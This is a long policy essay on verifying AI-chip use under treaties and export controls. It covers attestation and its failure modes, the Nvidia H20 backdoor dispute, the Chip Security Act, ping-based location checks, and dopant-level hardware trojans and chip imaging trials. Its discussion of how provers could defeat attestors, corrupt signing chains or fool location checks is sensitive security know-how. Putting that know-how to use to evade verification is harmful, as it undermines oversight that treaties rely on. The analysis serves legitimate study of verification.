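Attestation differs from random number generation in at least five ways. This comparison is an inference, since the works on random numbers and those on AI verification each discuss only their own subject.

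| | Random numbers from a processor | Attestation under an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What the user needs | A secret, meaning a number nobody else can predict | A true statement about what a chip has loaded |
| Who relies on the chip | Its owner | The verifier, perhaps a rival state |
| Who holds the chip | Its owner | The prover |
| Who gains from cheating | An outsider, such as a spy agency | The prover, perhaps with its government's help |
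| Whether a lie shows | No, but mixing can make it harmless | Not in the report itself, though other evidence may contradict it |

### One good source is enough for a secret

A kernel that hashes several sources together needs only one of them to have enough entropy, and nobody has to know which one. Bernstein and Lange concluded that a program that uses RDRAND directly has "no backup plan" when the generator fails, because it can only retry until it hangs, use bad data or stop encrypting.

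Mixing is safe only if a malicious source cannot see the other inputs. Bernstein explained on the cr.yp.to blog (2014) that a source that sees them can influence a few bits of the result, and called the common view that an extra source can never hurt "simply wrong". This influence makes little difference to most keys, but with some common signature schemes it can be enough to expose the private key. Bernstein advised collecting enough entropy once and deriving every later number from it by a fixed calculation, which gives a bad source very few chances to interfere. Most systems instead keep adding new entropy.

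*Malicious Entropy Attacks*, a reply on an internet standards mailing list, objected that the common view had only ever applied when the other inputs stay secret. In another reply, *Entropy Attacks!*, John Kelsey (2014), one of the designers of Yarrow, suggested that worried developers could read RDRAND first and collect from the other sources afterwards, because Intel's generator cannot predict entropy that does not exist yet. He thought this was "probably pointless paranoia", since a hostile processor would defeat most security anyway.

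Developers can therefore go some way towards making a bad random source harmless, but no similar precaution works for a false attestation report.

### A second report can only reveal a disagreement

Suppose two devices report that a GPU has loaded the approved firmware and a third reports something else. Hashing the three reports together would give a string that an inspector can't use to learn anything about the firmware. An inspector who compares the reports learns that at least one is wrong, but not which one. If all three agree, they may all be true, or the prover may have corrupted all three.

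Garrett's *What does Remote Attestation buy you?* explains that you can trust what a computer tells you if it is running trustworthy code, but you can't rely on the computer to tell you whether it is. The usual solution is to add an independent agent that signs reports of what the computer is running. On most PCs, this agent is a small security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). It helps a great deal against hackers who have taken over the main software, but if the prover may have corrupted the agent too, the inspector can't rely on its reports either.

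Attestation does have an advantage over random numbers, because a report about a GPU is a claim about the physical world that other evidence can contradict, whereas no outside fact can show that a random number was predictable. For example, if a data center's chips report that they are idle while the building draws full power, something is wrong. Such evidence is useful because it doesn't come from the chip that signed the report.

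### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that each component has a 5 percent chance of failing and that failures are independent.

A random source counts as failed here when the attacker knows everything it delivers. If each of three mixed sources has enough entropy on its own, the attacker succeeds only when all three fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

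Attestation depends on a chain in which every link has to hold. If the links are the signing key, the firmware and the authority that issues certificates, and each has a 95 percent chance of holding, all three hold with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857, so the chain breaks 14.3 percent of the time. That is more than 1,000 times as often as a mix of three equally reliable random sources, which fails only if all three fail. Adding a fourth source would cut the mix's risk of failure to 1 in 160,000, while adding a fourth link would raise the chain's to 18.5 percent. With eight links, roughly the number of parties behind an Nvidia report, the chain's risk would be about 34 percent.

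For redundancy, an inspector can use three separate attestors (devices that each report on the same GPU) and accept a claim only if all three confirm it. A false claim then passes only if all three fail, which again happens 0.0125 percent of the time. But attestors also sometimes reject honest reports, because reference values go out of date or software has bugs. If each attestor wrongly rejects an honest report 2 percent of the time, at least one of the three will do so 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9 percent of the time. An inspector who finds that rate too high could accept claims that any two attestors confirm.

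| Rule | A false report passes | An honest report fails |
|---|---|---|
| One attestor | 5% | 2% |
| Three attestors, all must agree | 0.0125% | 5.9% |
| Three attestors, two must agree | 0.73% | 0.12% |

On a cluster of 900 servers, requiring all three to agree would produce about 53 false alarms in every round of checks. Accepting any two would produce about one, but would make a false report 58 times as likely to pass. Mixing random numbers doesn't require this choice, because an extra random source can't cause a false alarm.

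The 0.0125 percent figure is also too low, because each attestor depends on its own chain. If each chain has three links and so fails 14.3 percent of the time, all three attestors fail together 0.29 percent of the time, or about 1 in 345.

### What to do with an alarm

False alarms are more than a minor nuisance because inspectors cannot tell them from real ones. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that works on AI risk), points out that a mismatch does not indicate its own cause. It could be an attempt to cheat, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or checking software that misjudged an unusual case.

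If inspectors usually attribute alarms to malfunctions, a cheat can use the same excuse, but if they treat every bug as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of what ambiguous technical evidence can lead to, and wants the parties to measure typical false alarms beforehand and agree on how to investigate them. Designs built on cross-checks also need such procedures. In Cankaya's design, the prover and verifier each run their own machine, and any disagreement between the machines blocks the release of the result and starts an investigation.

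Baker and colleagues list possible responses in order of increasing severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks on a narrow point, a temporary pause of the computers in question, and partial penalties. With 53 alarms a round, nearly all would have to end with the request for clarification. That would suit a patient cheat fairly well, so reducing the false alarm rate probably matters as much as making the attestors harder to fool.

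### Shared vendors, shared governments

The calculation is also valid only if failures are independent, and a prover's government has a strong incentive to make them happen together. Suppose that, in addition to the separate failures, there is a 1 percent chance that one government has compromised all three attestors. A false report would then pass about 1.01 percent of the time, roughly 80 times as often as before. Adding ten more attestors from companies under the same government would not bring this below 1 percent.

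Buying from several companies is therefore not enough. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are competitors, so a design flaw in one company's chips may well be absent from another's, but all three are American and subject to the same government. Cankaya considers it unlikely that rival states would trust commercial vendors to hold out against foreign governments, "let alone their own governments", and so requires that verification never depend on a single chain of trust. This caution is reasonable, since the 2013 documents show that the NSA's project covered both American and foreign companies. Crypto AG's customers could not have found the weakness in its cipher machines by comparing two of them, because the outputs would have matched.

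Random sources can also share a cause of failure, as RDRAND and jitter from the same processor do. But independent randomness is easy to get, because the timing of a person's typing or of packets arriving from a distant network originates outside the chip, and no vendor has to supply it. An independent attestor for an AI chip, by contrast, has to come from a manufacturer that the prover's government cannot influence, and the prover has to let it into the building.

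### Cheats choose the weakest point

Treating failure as a matter of chance is also misleading because a prover looks for the part that is easiest to defeat, whereas a noise circuit may wear out at random. Baker and colleagues argue that a system's chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly that of its weakest part. Suppose an inspector would catch 95 percent of false training records, 95 percent of false test results and 40 percent of undeclared clusters. The average is 77 percent, but a sensible cheat would build an undeclared cluster and face only a 40 percent chance of being caught.

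Cankaya notes that a prover could also test attacks in secret on copies of the equipment and use only those that had proved reliable. The 5 percent in the illustration would then be better read as the chance that the prover has found a working attack at all, not the chance that any one attempt succeeds. If the prover has found one, it may succeed every time, and checking every hour would then add almost nothing.

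For real chips, 5 percent per link may be optimistic. Baker and colleagues call the record of chip security features "mixed at best", with individual researchers on small budgets repeatedly defeating those of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. The count is partly the result of companies looking harder, and a flaw that a company can fix is much less dangerous than one it doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues also say that some products have improved, but a state needs only one flaw that nobody else has found.

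Recovery is also harder for attestation. When AMD's RDSEED failed in 2025, Linux developers hid the instruction and the kernel kept using its other sources of randomness. An attestation chain can't work without its signing key. A vendor can fix some flaws in firmware but usually not those in the hardware itself. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

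### Each side fears the other's device

Someone who uses RDRAND to make a key only has to worry that an outsider can predict the key. Attestation between rival states has to satisfy two parties who fear each other. Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies to break the rules unnoticed, and the verifier is another such alliance trying to steal the prover's models, code and training data.

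A verifier can guard against false reports by bringing its own device from a supplier it trusts, but this puts a rival's electronics next to the prover's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring devices could hide functions for espionage or sabotage. They suggest keeping such devices off the internet, which would make it harder for the devices to send out stolen data and for the verifier to send a harmful command to many of them at once.

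According to Cankaya, a dishonest device could leak information by disagreeing on purpose, with each deliberate fault passing one bit to the verifier, so the two sides should agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate. A high rate of accidental false alarms would make these signals easier to hide, so both the prover and the verifier have an interest in keeping that rate low.

The other fear is that a verifier could control the chips remotely. Some proposals go beyond reporting and would have AI chips slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a new licence. A verifier that issues the licences can enforce the treaty, but it can also switch off a rival's AI industry over an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. In a milder version, a few of the prover's own chips would issue the licences while the verifier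 watched every request, so the verifier would know which chips were running but could not stop them.

A kernel can add random numbers from a supplier it distrusts to its entropy pool while giving that supplier almost no access, as long as the supplier can't see the other inputs. An attestor, however, has to examine what it reports on, so using a rival's attestor always gives the rival some access.

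### Why many open source developers opposed attestation itself

Attestation had opponents long before anyone proposed it for AI treaties. They mainly feared that it would work, and that computers would accurately report their owners' software to companies whether the owners liked it or not. This was almost the reverse of the worry about RDRAND, which was that the chip would secretly fail its owner.

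The argument began in the early 2000s, when the computer industry was planning "trusted computing", in which each machine would contain signing and encryption keys kept secret from its owner. Richard Stallman had founded the free software movement, which holds that users should be able to study and change the programs they run. In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he called the plan "treacherous computing" because he thought it was designed to make computers systematically disobey their owners. LWN's *The EFF's report on trusted computing* (2003) similarly complained that a computer which treats its owner as an attacker is no longer really the owner's.

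The most careful version came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, in comments on the industry's design principles. In *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, Schoen (2004) did not object to making devices more trustworthy, but he thought the worst thing about attestations was that they "decouple that trust from trust in the device's owner". He argued that security always means enforcing somebody's policy against somebody else, so people should ask whose policy a chip enforces.

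Schoen also expected attestation to harm competition even when nobody intended it. Whoever checks the reports has to study each system before accepting it, which could cost millions of dollars, so they will start with the popular systems and may never get to the rest. His example was Netrek, an open source online game whose servers accepted only approved copies of the program to stop cheating. Anyone could read and change the code, but players with a changed copy could not join games on those servers.

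His best-known remedy, owner override, would let owners decide what their machines report. A report would then show that nobody had changed the software without the owner's knowledge, but the owner might have changed it and concealed the change. Such reports would still protect a company against hackers who tamper with its computers.

### The defenders' reply, and what happened on phones

Garrett, a Linux developer who has built attestation tools, thought the early fears were justified but that practical problems had kept them from coming true. He listed three of these problems on the blog mjg59 in November 2016. Until fairly recently, nobody could prove that a signature came from a real TPM. Nobody could prove that it came from the TPM in the computer being checked, so a dishonest user could borrow a report from another machine. And PCs vary so much that it was usually impossible to say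 what a correct report should contain. In the summary of his 2019 talk, he said attestation had once been "an object of fear" among open source developers, but that their concerns had "largely not been realised".

Garrett also argued that attestation can work in the user's favour by letting a visitor check a website. Someone about to leak documents to journalists through SecureDrop could first verify that the server was running SecureDrop. He acknowledged that the proof still depends on the TPM's manufacturer having kept control of its keys. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* gives two large examples of users checking servers. Since 2017, the messaging app Signal has let users' phones check the server that handles their contacts, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute lets a user's device refuse any server that cannot prove what it is running.

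Opinion among Linux developers has softened since. In *Don't fear the TPM*, McDowell (2025) told a Debian conference that TPMs were gaining popularity after many years as something to disable or avoid. In January 2026, several leading Linux developers launched Amutable, a company that aims to make the integrity of Linux systems verifiable (heise online, *Secure Linux*). In a Hacker News discussion started by hornedhob, a reader asked how the company would avoid making Stallman's fears come true. Aleksa Sarai, an engineer at Amutable, answered that the company's plans were based on "users having full control of their keys".

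Phones have gone the other way. In 2015 Stallman added a note to his essay that the TPMs then available for PCs were "not dangerous", because they had failed at remote attestation. By 2022 he had reversed this judgment because newer TPMs did support remote attestation. He also pointed out that Google's checks on Android already stopped some banking apps from running on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android. In 2023 Google proposed a similar check for web browsers, Web Environment Integrity, but dropped it after a public outcry. Cory Doctorow argued in Pluralistic's *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* (2026) that an experimental Google check, which uses a phone to verify its owner to a website, revives the idea.

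Garrett's 2019 judgment was therefore fair for PCs but has not held up on phones, probably because his third obstacle is much smaller there. A few companies decide which phone systems are approved. AI accelerators are closer to phones than to PCs in this respect, since Nvidia makes few models and publishes reference values for each firmware version.

### Whether the objection applies to a treaty

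EFF's *WEI?*, written against the browser proposal, says people should have the "final say" over what their computers tell others, and defends their right to send false answers to websites. Owner override of this kind would defeat the purpose of a treaty, because the owner of the chips is the party under inspection, and the inspector needs to rule out false answers from it.

EFF opposed a ban on attestation, though, and accepted that it might suit voting machines, whose makers could use it to check them in the field. A data center covered by a treaty seems closer to a voting machine than to a personal computer. Its owner is a company or a state with lawyers and negotiators. Unlike people whose bank stops accepting their phone, the state has agreed to the checks in exchange for the right to check others.

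The objection is stronger if manufacturers build treaty functions into every chip they sell, because most buyers will never have agreed to them. Schoen thought it might be possible to provide attestation for customers who need to check an untrusted owner without spreading it to consumers. For AI, that would mean requiring attestation only of accelerators in large data centers, so owners of gaming cards and laptops would still control what their machines report.

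## Disputes over hidden functions in AI chips

The United States and China are already arguing about what American AI chips might do without their owners' consent. The dispute began with the H20, a GPU that Nvidia made weak enough to sell in China under US export controls. The US government stopped those sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip and submit documents about them, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025).

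### The accusation against the H20

The regulator alleged that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and remote shutdown functions. Its announcement, quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), attributed the discovery to unnamed "US AI experts". No public evidence supported the claim at the time, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, and none appears to have come out since.

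The regulator may have been thinking of a debate in Washington. Earlier in 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who had designed chips as a particle physicist, told Reuters that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts who spoke to Reuters agreed. Foster planned a bill requiring US regulators to write rules on tracking chips and on preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chinese regulator described almost the same two functions. If this debate was its source, the regulator presented functions that Nvidia could build as ones its chips already had.

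Chinese authorities soon began to discourage purchases. On August 10, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster called the H20 unsafe and not very advanced (Reuters, *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media*, 2025). Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) described official notices that advised companies against the chip, most strongly for government and national security work. The regulator also reportedly told more than a dozen technology companies to suspend new purchases until it finished a security investigation (Reuters, *China urges local firms to avoid Nvidia H20 chips over security concerns*). By late October, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20s under its new American licences, according to Game Industry Library's summary of the company's quarterly filing (2025).

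The same thing happened in 2026 with the H200, a more powerful GPU. The US government began considering licences for it in January and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing then restricted imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, while several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. In November it told investors that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

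Beijing's restrictions are weak evidence of whether the H20 was safe. The government wants China to depend less on American technology, so it had a reason to limit imports even if it believed Nvidia. The companies that would have used the chips seem to have worried less, since they kept buying them when they could.

### Nvidia's case and the Clipper chip

Nvidia denied the accusation. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argued that the company's chips do not and should not have such functions. According to CPO Magazine, Reber was writing at least as much for American lawmakers as for the Chinese regulator. This seems right, because much of the statement is about proposals to require such functions.

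Reber mainly argued that anyone who finds a secret way into a chip can use it, which makes it "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's GPUs are in medical scanners, air traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, so a stolen shutdown command could do a lot of damage. Good security uses several layers of protection so that no single failure is fatal, and a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Reber also pointed out that governments and companies worked together to remove the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown after researchers found them, and he saw no reason to start adding weaknesses on purpose.

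His historical example is the Clipper chip, which the NSA developed and the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications, but a system called key escrow let the government obtain the keys and read the messages. The government encouraged manufacturers to adopt the chip, which cost about $16 to $26, but few did. In 1994 a research paper showed that the chip protected the government's access with a check value of only 16 bits, which has 65,536 possibilities. Users could defeat the check and keep encrypting their messages while blocking the NSA's access. The government dropped the project in 1996.

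The Clipper chip supports Nvidia's case, though not quite in the way Reber used it. He wrote that its flaws could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system, but the 1994 flaw mainly helped users escape surveillance. It is better evidence that people will look for ways around controls aimed at them. The government had also announced the chip's backdoor, so the episode shows that buyers may reject a function even when they know about it.

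### Whether a location check is a backdoor

Supporters of location checks can reply that a disclosed, narrow check differs from a backdoor. If the chip only reports its location, nobody can use the check to read the owner's data or stop the owner's work. The Clipper chip, by contrast, gave the government access to what people wrote and said.

This is a good reply to most of Reber's statement, which is about remote shutdown and barely mentions location. Reber made a similar distinction. He accepted "optional software features, controlled by the user", such as those for finding a lost phone, but objected to controls wired permanently into a chip.

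In December 2025, Nvidia introduced a location check of its own in Fleet Intelligence, GPU monitoring software that can indicate which country the chips are in. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, customers could choose whether to install the software, which uses the GPUs' confidential computing features. So Foster was at least partly right that the necessary parts were already in the chips. This does not confirm the Chinese accusation, because the software was optional and Nvidia announced it publicly. But it shows that a company can sell a feature for one purpose and later use it, through software, to add a different function.

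On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the previously optional Fleet Intelligence software for "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A neocloud that has to run the software to get GPUs no longer has the kind of control that Reber described, although the software still isn't a secret backdoor or a circuit in the chip.

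### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, shortly before the Chinese accusation. The bill is meant to stop smugglers from moving advanced chips to countries where American companies may not sell them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main provisions, though Rehman claims no legal expertise.

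The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced chips within one year of the act becoming law. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, as long as it gave reliable evidence of whether someone had diverted the chip to a forbidden country. The options include inspections of the buyer's site, statements by the companies involved, and "ping-based" checks, in which the chip's response to a signal reveals roughly where it is. The department would choose among them, so the act would not necessarily add anything new to a chip.

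Companies would have to tell BIS if a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, or if there was evidence of tampering. The department would also study stronger mechanisms for up to two years and could then take up to two more years to require them. Rehman objects that this timetable is too slow, and that "periodic" inspections give smugglers time to move chips before an inspector arrives. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by also visiting at short notice.

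The provision on stronger mechanisms is probably the most worrying for a foreign buyer, because it leaves open what later chips would have to do. The 2025 wording was even broader. According to CPO Magazine, it covered unspecified mechanisms to achieve "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the commerce secretary approved.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, who cosponsors the bill, said in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on November 12 that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives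 never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is practical, so his account is weak evidence on its own. But eighteen days later Nvidia announced that it would require its own location software, which makes his account much more believable. The association could still be right that the checks are untested, since a company might build a check that smugglers can defeat.

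By early December 2026, the act was close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach the act and two other chip export bills to the defense bill. His was the last approval they needed, and Congress expected to release the whole package within days. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

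### How a location check works

A ping-based check limits how far away a chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. A server at a known location (a landmark) sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. If the answer arrives 2 milliseconds later, the signals have travelled at most 600 kilometers there and back, so the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from a landmark in Singapore, would need at least about 25 milliseconds to answer. The chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer.

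In practice, signals travel more slowly through cables, take indirect routes and wait in network equipment. An unexplained delay of only 0.2 milliseconds adds about 30 kilometers to the possible distance. Voltgrid News, citing the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not always from the nearest part of Malaysia.

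In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared several methods of tracking chips by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were. They preferred ping-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, because they thought this more robust than inventory software, video inspections or asking owners to mail chips in. Inspections alone would cost more as the number of chips grew.

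They concluded that location checks are feasible at a "non-trivial cost", would give investigators leads, and would make smuggling more expensive. But they found significant shortcomings that they thought had received too little attention. CPO Magazine was more skeptical and argued that tracking would mostly reveal smuggling routes officials already know about.

If a chip's owner disconnects it, it cannot answer a location check, and the regulator cannot tell whether it is in a forbidden country, broken or in storage. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If 1 percent were offline for ordinary reasons during a check, investigators would have more than 1,000 chips to ask about. Like attestation, the check also depends on the chip's signing key staying secret.

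These checks are therefore more useful for deciding where to send inspectors than for proving that a particular chip has not moved. A treaty on AI training could use them the same way, to help maintain a register of chips.

### How the evidence compares with 2013

The doubts about RDRAND in 2013 and about the H20 in 2025 rest on quite different evidence.

| | Random number generators, 2013 | Nvidia's H20, 2025 and after |
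|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a government wanted such a function | Leaked NSA documents about a secret program | Public bills in the US Congress |
| Whether anyone named a product | No published document named a processor's generator | The Chinese regulator named the H20 |
| Published evidence of the function itself | None for Intel's or VIA's generators | None for a hidden tracker or kill switch |
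| Who raised the alarm | A former contractor, with the agency's own documents | A rival government that wants to replace American chips |

The evidence of intent was stronger in 2013. The NSA had described Bullrun and its other work on commercial products in documents it never expected the public to read, so it had little reason to mislead. The Chinese regulator named a particular chip but gave outsiders nothing to check. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quoted Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, as saying he was "skeptical" because the announcement had so little detail.

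Nvidia's denial doesn't settle the question either. It is broader than Marvell's statement that it had not "knowingly" built in a backdoor, but Nvidia too can speak only for what it knows. Nvidia also had billions of dollars in sales at stake.

The public debate in Congress is slight evidence against a secret kill switch. Lawmakers have spent more than a year trying to require tracking, which would be odd if they knew that Nvidia's chips already had it. But an intelligence agency might not tell them. A hidden function in the H20 therefore remains possible, as it was for RDRAND, but the accusation alone is only weak evidence for one.

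### What a required function does to a buyer's trust

If a law describes what a chip has to do, a foreign buyer can decide whether to accept that and can look for behavior that doesn't fit the description. Linux users who suspected a backdoor in RDRAND had no such description to check it against.

However, the buyer also learns that the US government can require functions in Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia will comply. The buyer still cannot check that the disclosed function is the only one, because most of the firmware is closed. The function may also expand, since Foster told MIT Technology Review that he planned a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate and to pass a check before connecting.

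A remote shutdown function would be a much bigger change than a location check, because it could make the chip depend on an outside connection to run. David Leppik, another reader of Schneier's post, pointed out that remote management would not work in a data center that blocks outside connections, so the chip would either carry on as normal or stop. If it carries on, its owner can prevent a remote shutdown by disconnecting it, but if it needs a fresh licence to keep running, disconnecting it will cause a shutdown. Whether the chip works without permission from abroad therefore matters more to a buyer than whether a function is disclosed.

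Even a harmless location check makes it harder to disconnect a chip. The chip has to respond to an outside server, so its owner must leave open a channel that could also carry hidden messages. The owner could route the traffic through a computer that inspects it, but more careful inspection takes longer and makes the location check less precise, because every extra millisecond makes the chip look up to 150 kilometers farther away.

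CSET recommended that a trusted third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This would reassure American regulators who don't want Nvidia to check its own customers, but it would do little to reassure a Chinese buyer, because the US government would have approved the third party.

Companies may accept all this if they need the chips badly enough, but governments are less likely to. When Bloomberg reported the Chinese notices in August 2025, Nvidia replied that the Chinese government had never depended on American chips for its own work and that the US government "would not rely on chips from China", according to Reuters. Nvidia was trying to play down the security concern, but a treaty on AI training would require something close to the reliance that Nvidia said neither government would accept. Export controls make the problem worse than a treaty would, because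 they let the United States check chips abroad without giving anyone else the right to check American ones. Under a treaty, both sides could choose who ran the landmark servers, and each could see the other's results.

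## Opening the design and inspecting the chip

A buyer who suspects that a chip has hidden functions could ask the manufacturer to publish the design, then inspect some finished chips to see whether they match it. Linux developers could not do this with RDRAND, because Intel showed the details only to reviewers it had hired. Several researchers now propose open designs and physical inspection for the hardware that would verify a treaty on AI training.

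### What has to match

Engineers first describe a circuit in a language that resembles computer code. Software turns the description into a list of logic gates and connections, and then into a layout, which gives the position of every transistor and wire. A factory uses the layout to make masks, the stencils that pattern the silicon layer by layer. Levine (2020), in *The Die is Cast*, points out that somebody could insert a hardware trojan (a malicious change to the chip) at any of these stages. The trojan could come from the design software, a circuit block from another company, altered masks, or a fake that replaces the finished chip.

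Counterfeit parts are easy to buy. In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office set up a fictitious company and requested quotes for military-grade parts, using part numbers it had made up. It received at least 40 offers from vendors in China, and a handful of them delivered parts.

A verifier can trust a chip only if its design has no backdoor, its manufactured layout matches that design, and its firmware matches the published code. Inspecting one of these doesn't verify the others.

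| What the supplier opens | What a verifier can learn | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The design files | Whether reviewers can find a backdoor or a mistake in the design | Whether the factory made that design |
| Finished chips, for imaging | Whether those chips match the design, as far as the images show | Whether the design is honest, and whether the other chips match |
| The firmware's source code | What the firmware ought to do | Whether the chip runs it, since attestation can be believed only if the hardware is honest |

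According to Baker and colleagues, matching a chip to its design requires comparing the chip with the claimed layout, and then the claimed layout with the claimed design. Rerunning the design software could help with the second comparison, but designing a modern chip can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and the software may not produce the same layout twice. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to a design as an open research problem.

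Firmware has a similar gap. The first firmware to load takes part in measuring itself, so a malicious version might report a clean measurement. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that a verifier may also have to scan the memory where the chip stores that firmware.

Images of a chip can't show who knows its secret key. Even if the design, layout and firmware all matched, whoever loaded the key at the factory could have kept a copy. Publishing a design also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on what reviewers find. For example, products kept using Dual_EC_DRBG for years after the 2007 warnings.

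### A trojan with no extra parts

In August 2013, two weeks before the newspapers' stories about encryption, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues presented *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*. The paper described a trojan made by altering the dopants in some existing transistors, without adding any transistors or wires. Dopants are traces of other elements that a factory adds to silicon to control how it conducts electricity.

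One of their two targets was a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The attacker could reduce the entropy of its output from 128 bits to a smaller number of their choosing. With only 32 bits, far too few to be secure, the output still passed NIST's statistical tests. The altered generator also passed its built-in self-test, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors*. The self-test is the known-answer test that Intel's chip runs at startup.

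The other target was an encryption circuit built to resist attackers who measure its power consumption. The altered circuit still encrypted correctly, but its power consumption revealed the key to someone who knew what to look for. Comparing its output with that of another manufacturer's chip would therefore not have exposed the alteration.

Becker and colleagues argued that the trojans would resist most detection methods, including close optical inspection and comparison with a known-good chip, because all the wiring layers looked normal. They did not alter a real Intel processor, and they noted that nobody had yet found a hardware trojan outside academic research. They thought an attacker's main difficulty would probably be learning enough about the design and its tests. Publishing a design makes this easier for attackers as well as reviewers, although a dishonest factory already has the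 layout.

A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) disproved the claim that nobody could see the changes. It showed that a scanning electron microscope can tell the dopants apart. The microscope fires electrons at the chip, and regions with different doping charge up differently, so some contacts look brighter than others. An optical microscope showed almost no difference.

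The researchers tested the method on a purpose-built chip that used the same trick for a legitimate purpose, hiding a circuit from people who might copy it. Competitors can steal a design with the same microscope that verifiers use to find trojans, so manufacturers may have commercial reasons to make their chips hard to inspect.

Telling every combination of dopants apart took four times the magnification needed for a layer of wiring, and so up to 16 times as many images. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that 77 images at the lower magnification would cover a small AES circuit, which implies up to about 1,200 at the higher one. Their chip also came from the 180-nanometer (nm) manufacturing generation, while Nvidia's current GPUs belong to generations called 3 and 4 nm. These names once gave roughly the size of a chip's smallest features. The result shows that dopant changes are visible in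 principle, but not that anyone could check an AI accelerator for them.

### Detection rates in imaging trials

The best public trial of chip inspection, described plainly in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), used four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm generations. The researchers could not add trojans to finished chips, so one team secretly made ten changes to each chip's design files. A second team had to find the mismatches without knowing what or where they were. The second team ground and etched the chips from the back, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare each standard cell with the design. Standard cells are small ready-made circuits that designers choose from a library to build most of a chip.

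These are the results reported by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, with added and replaced cells counted together:

| Generation | Cells on the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 hours |
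| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 hours |

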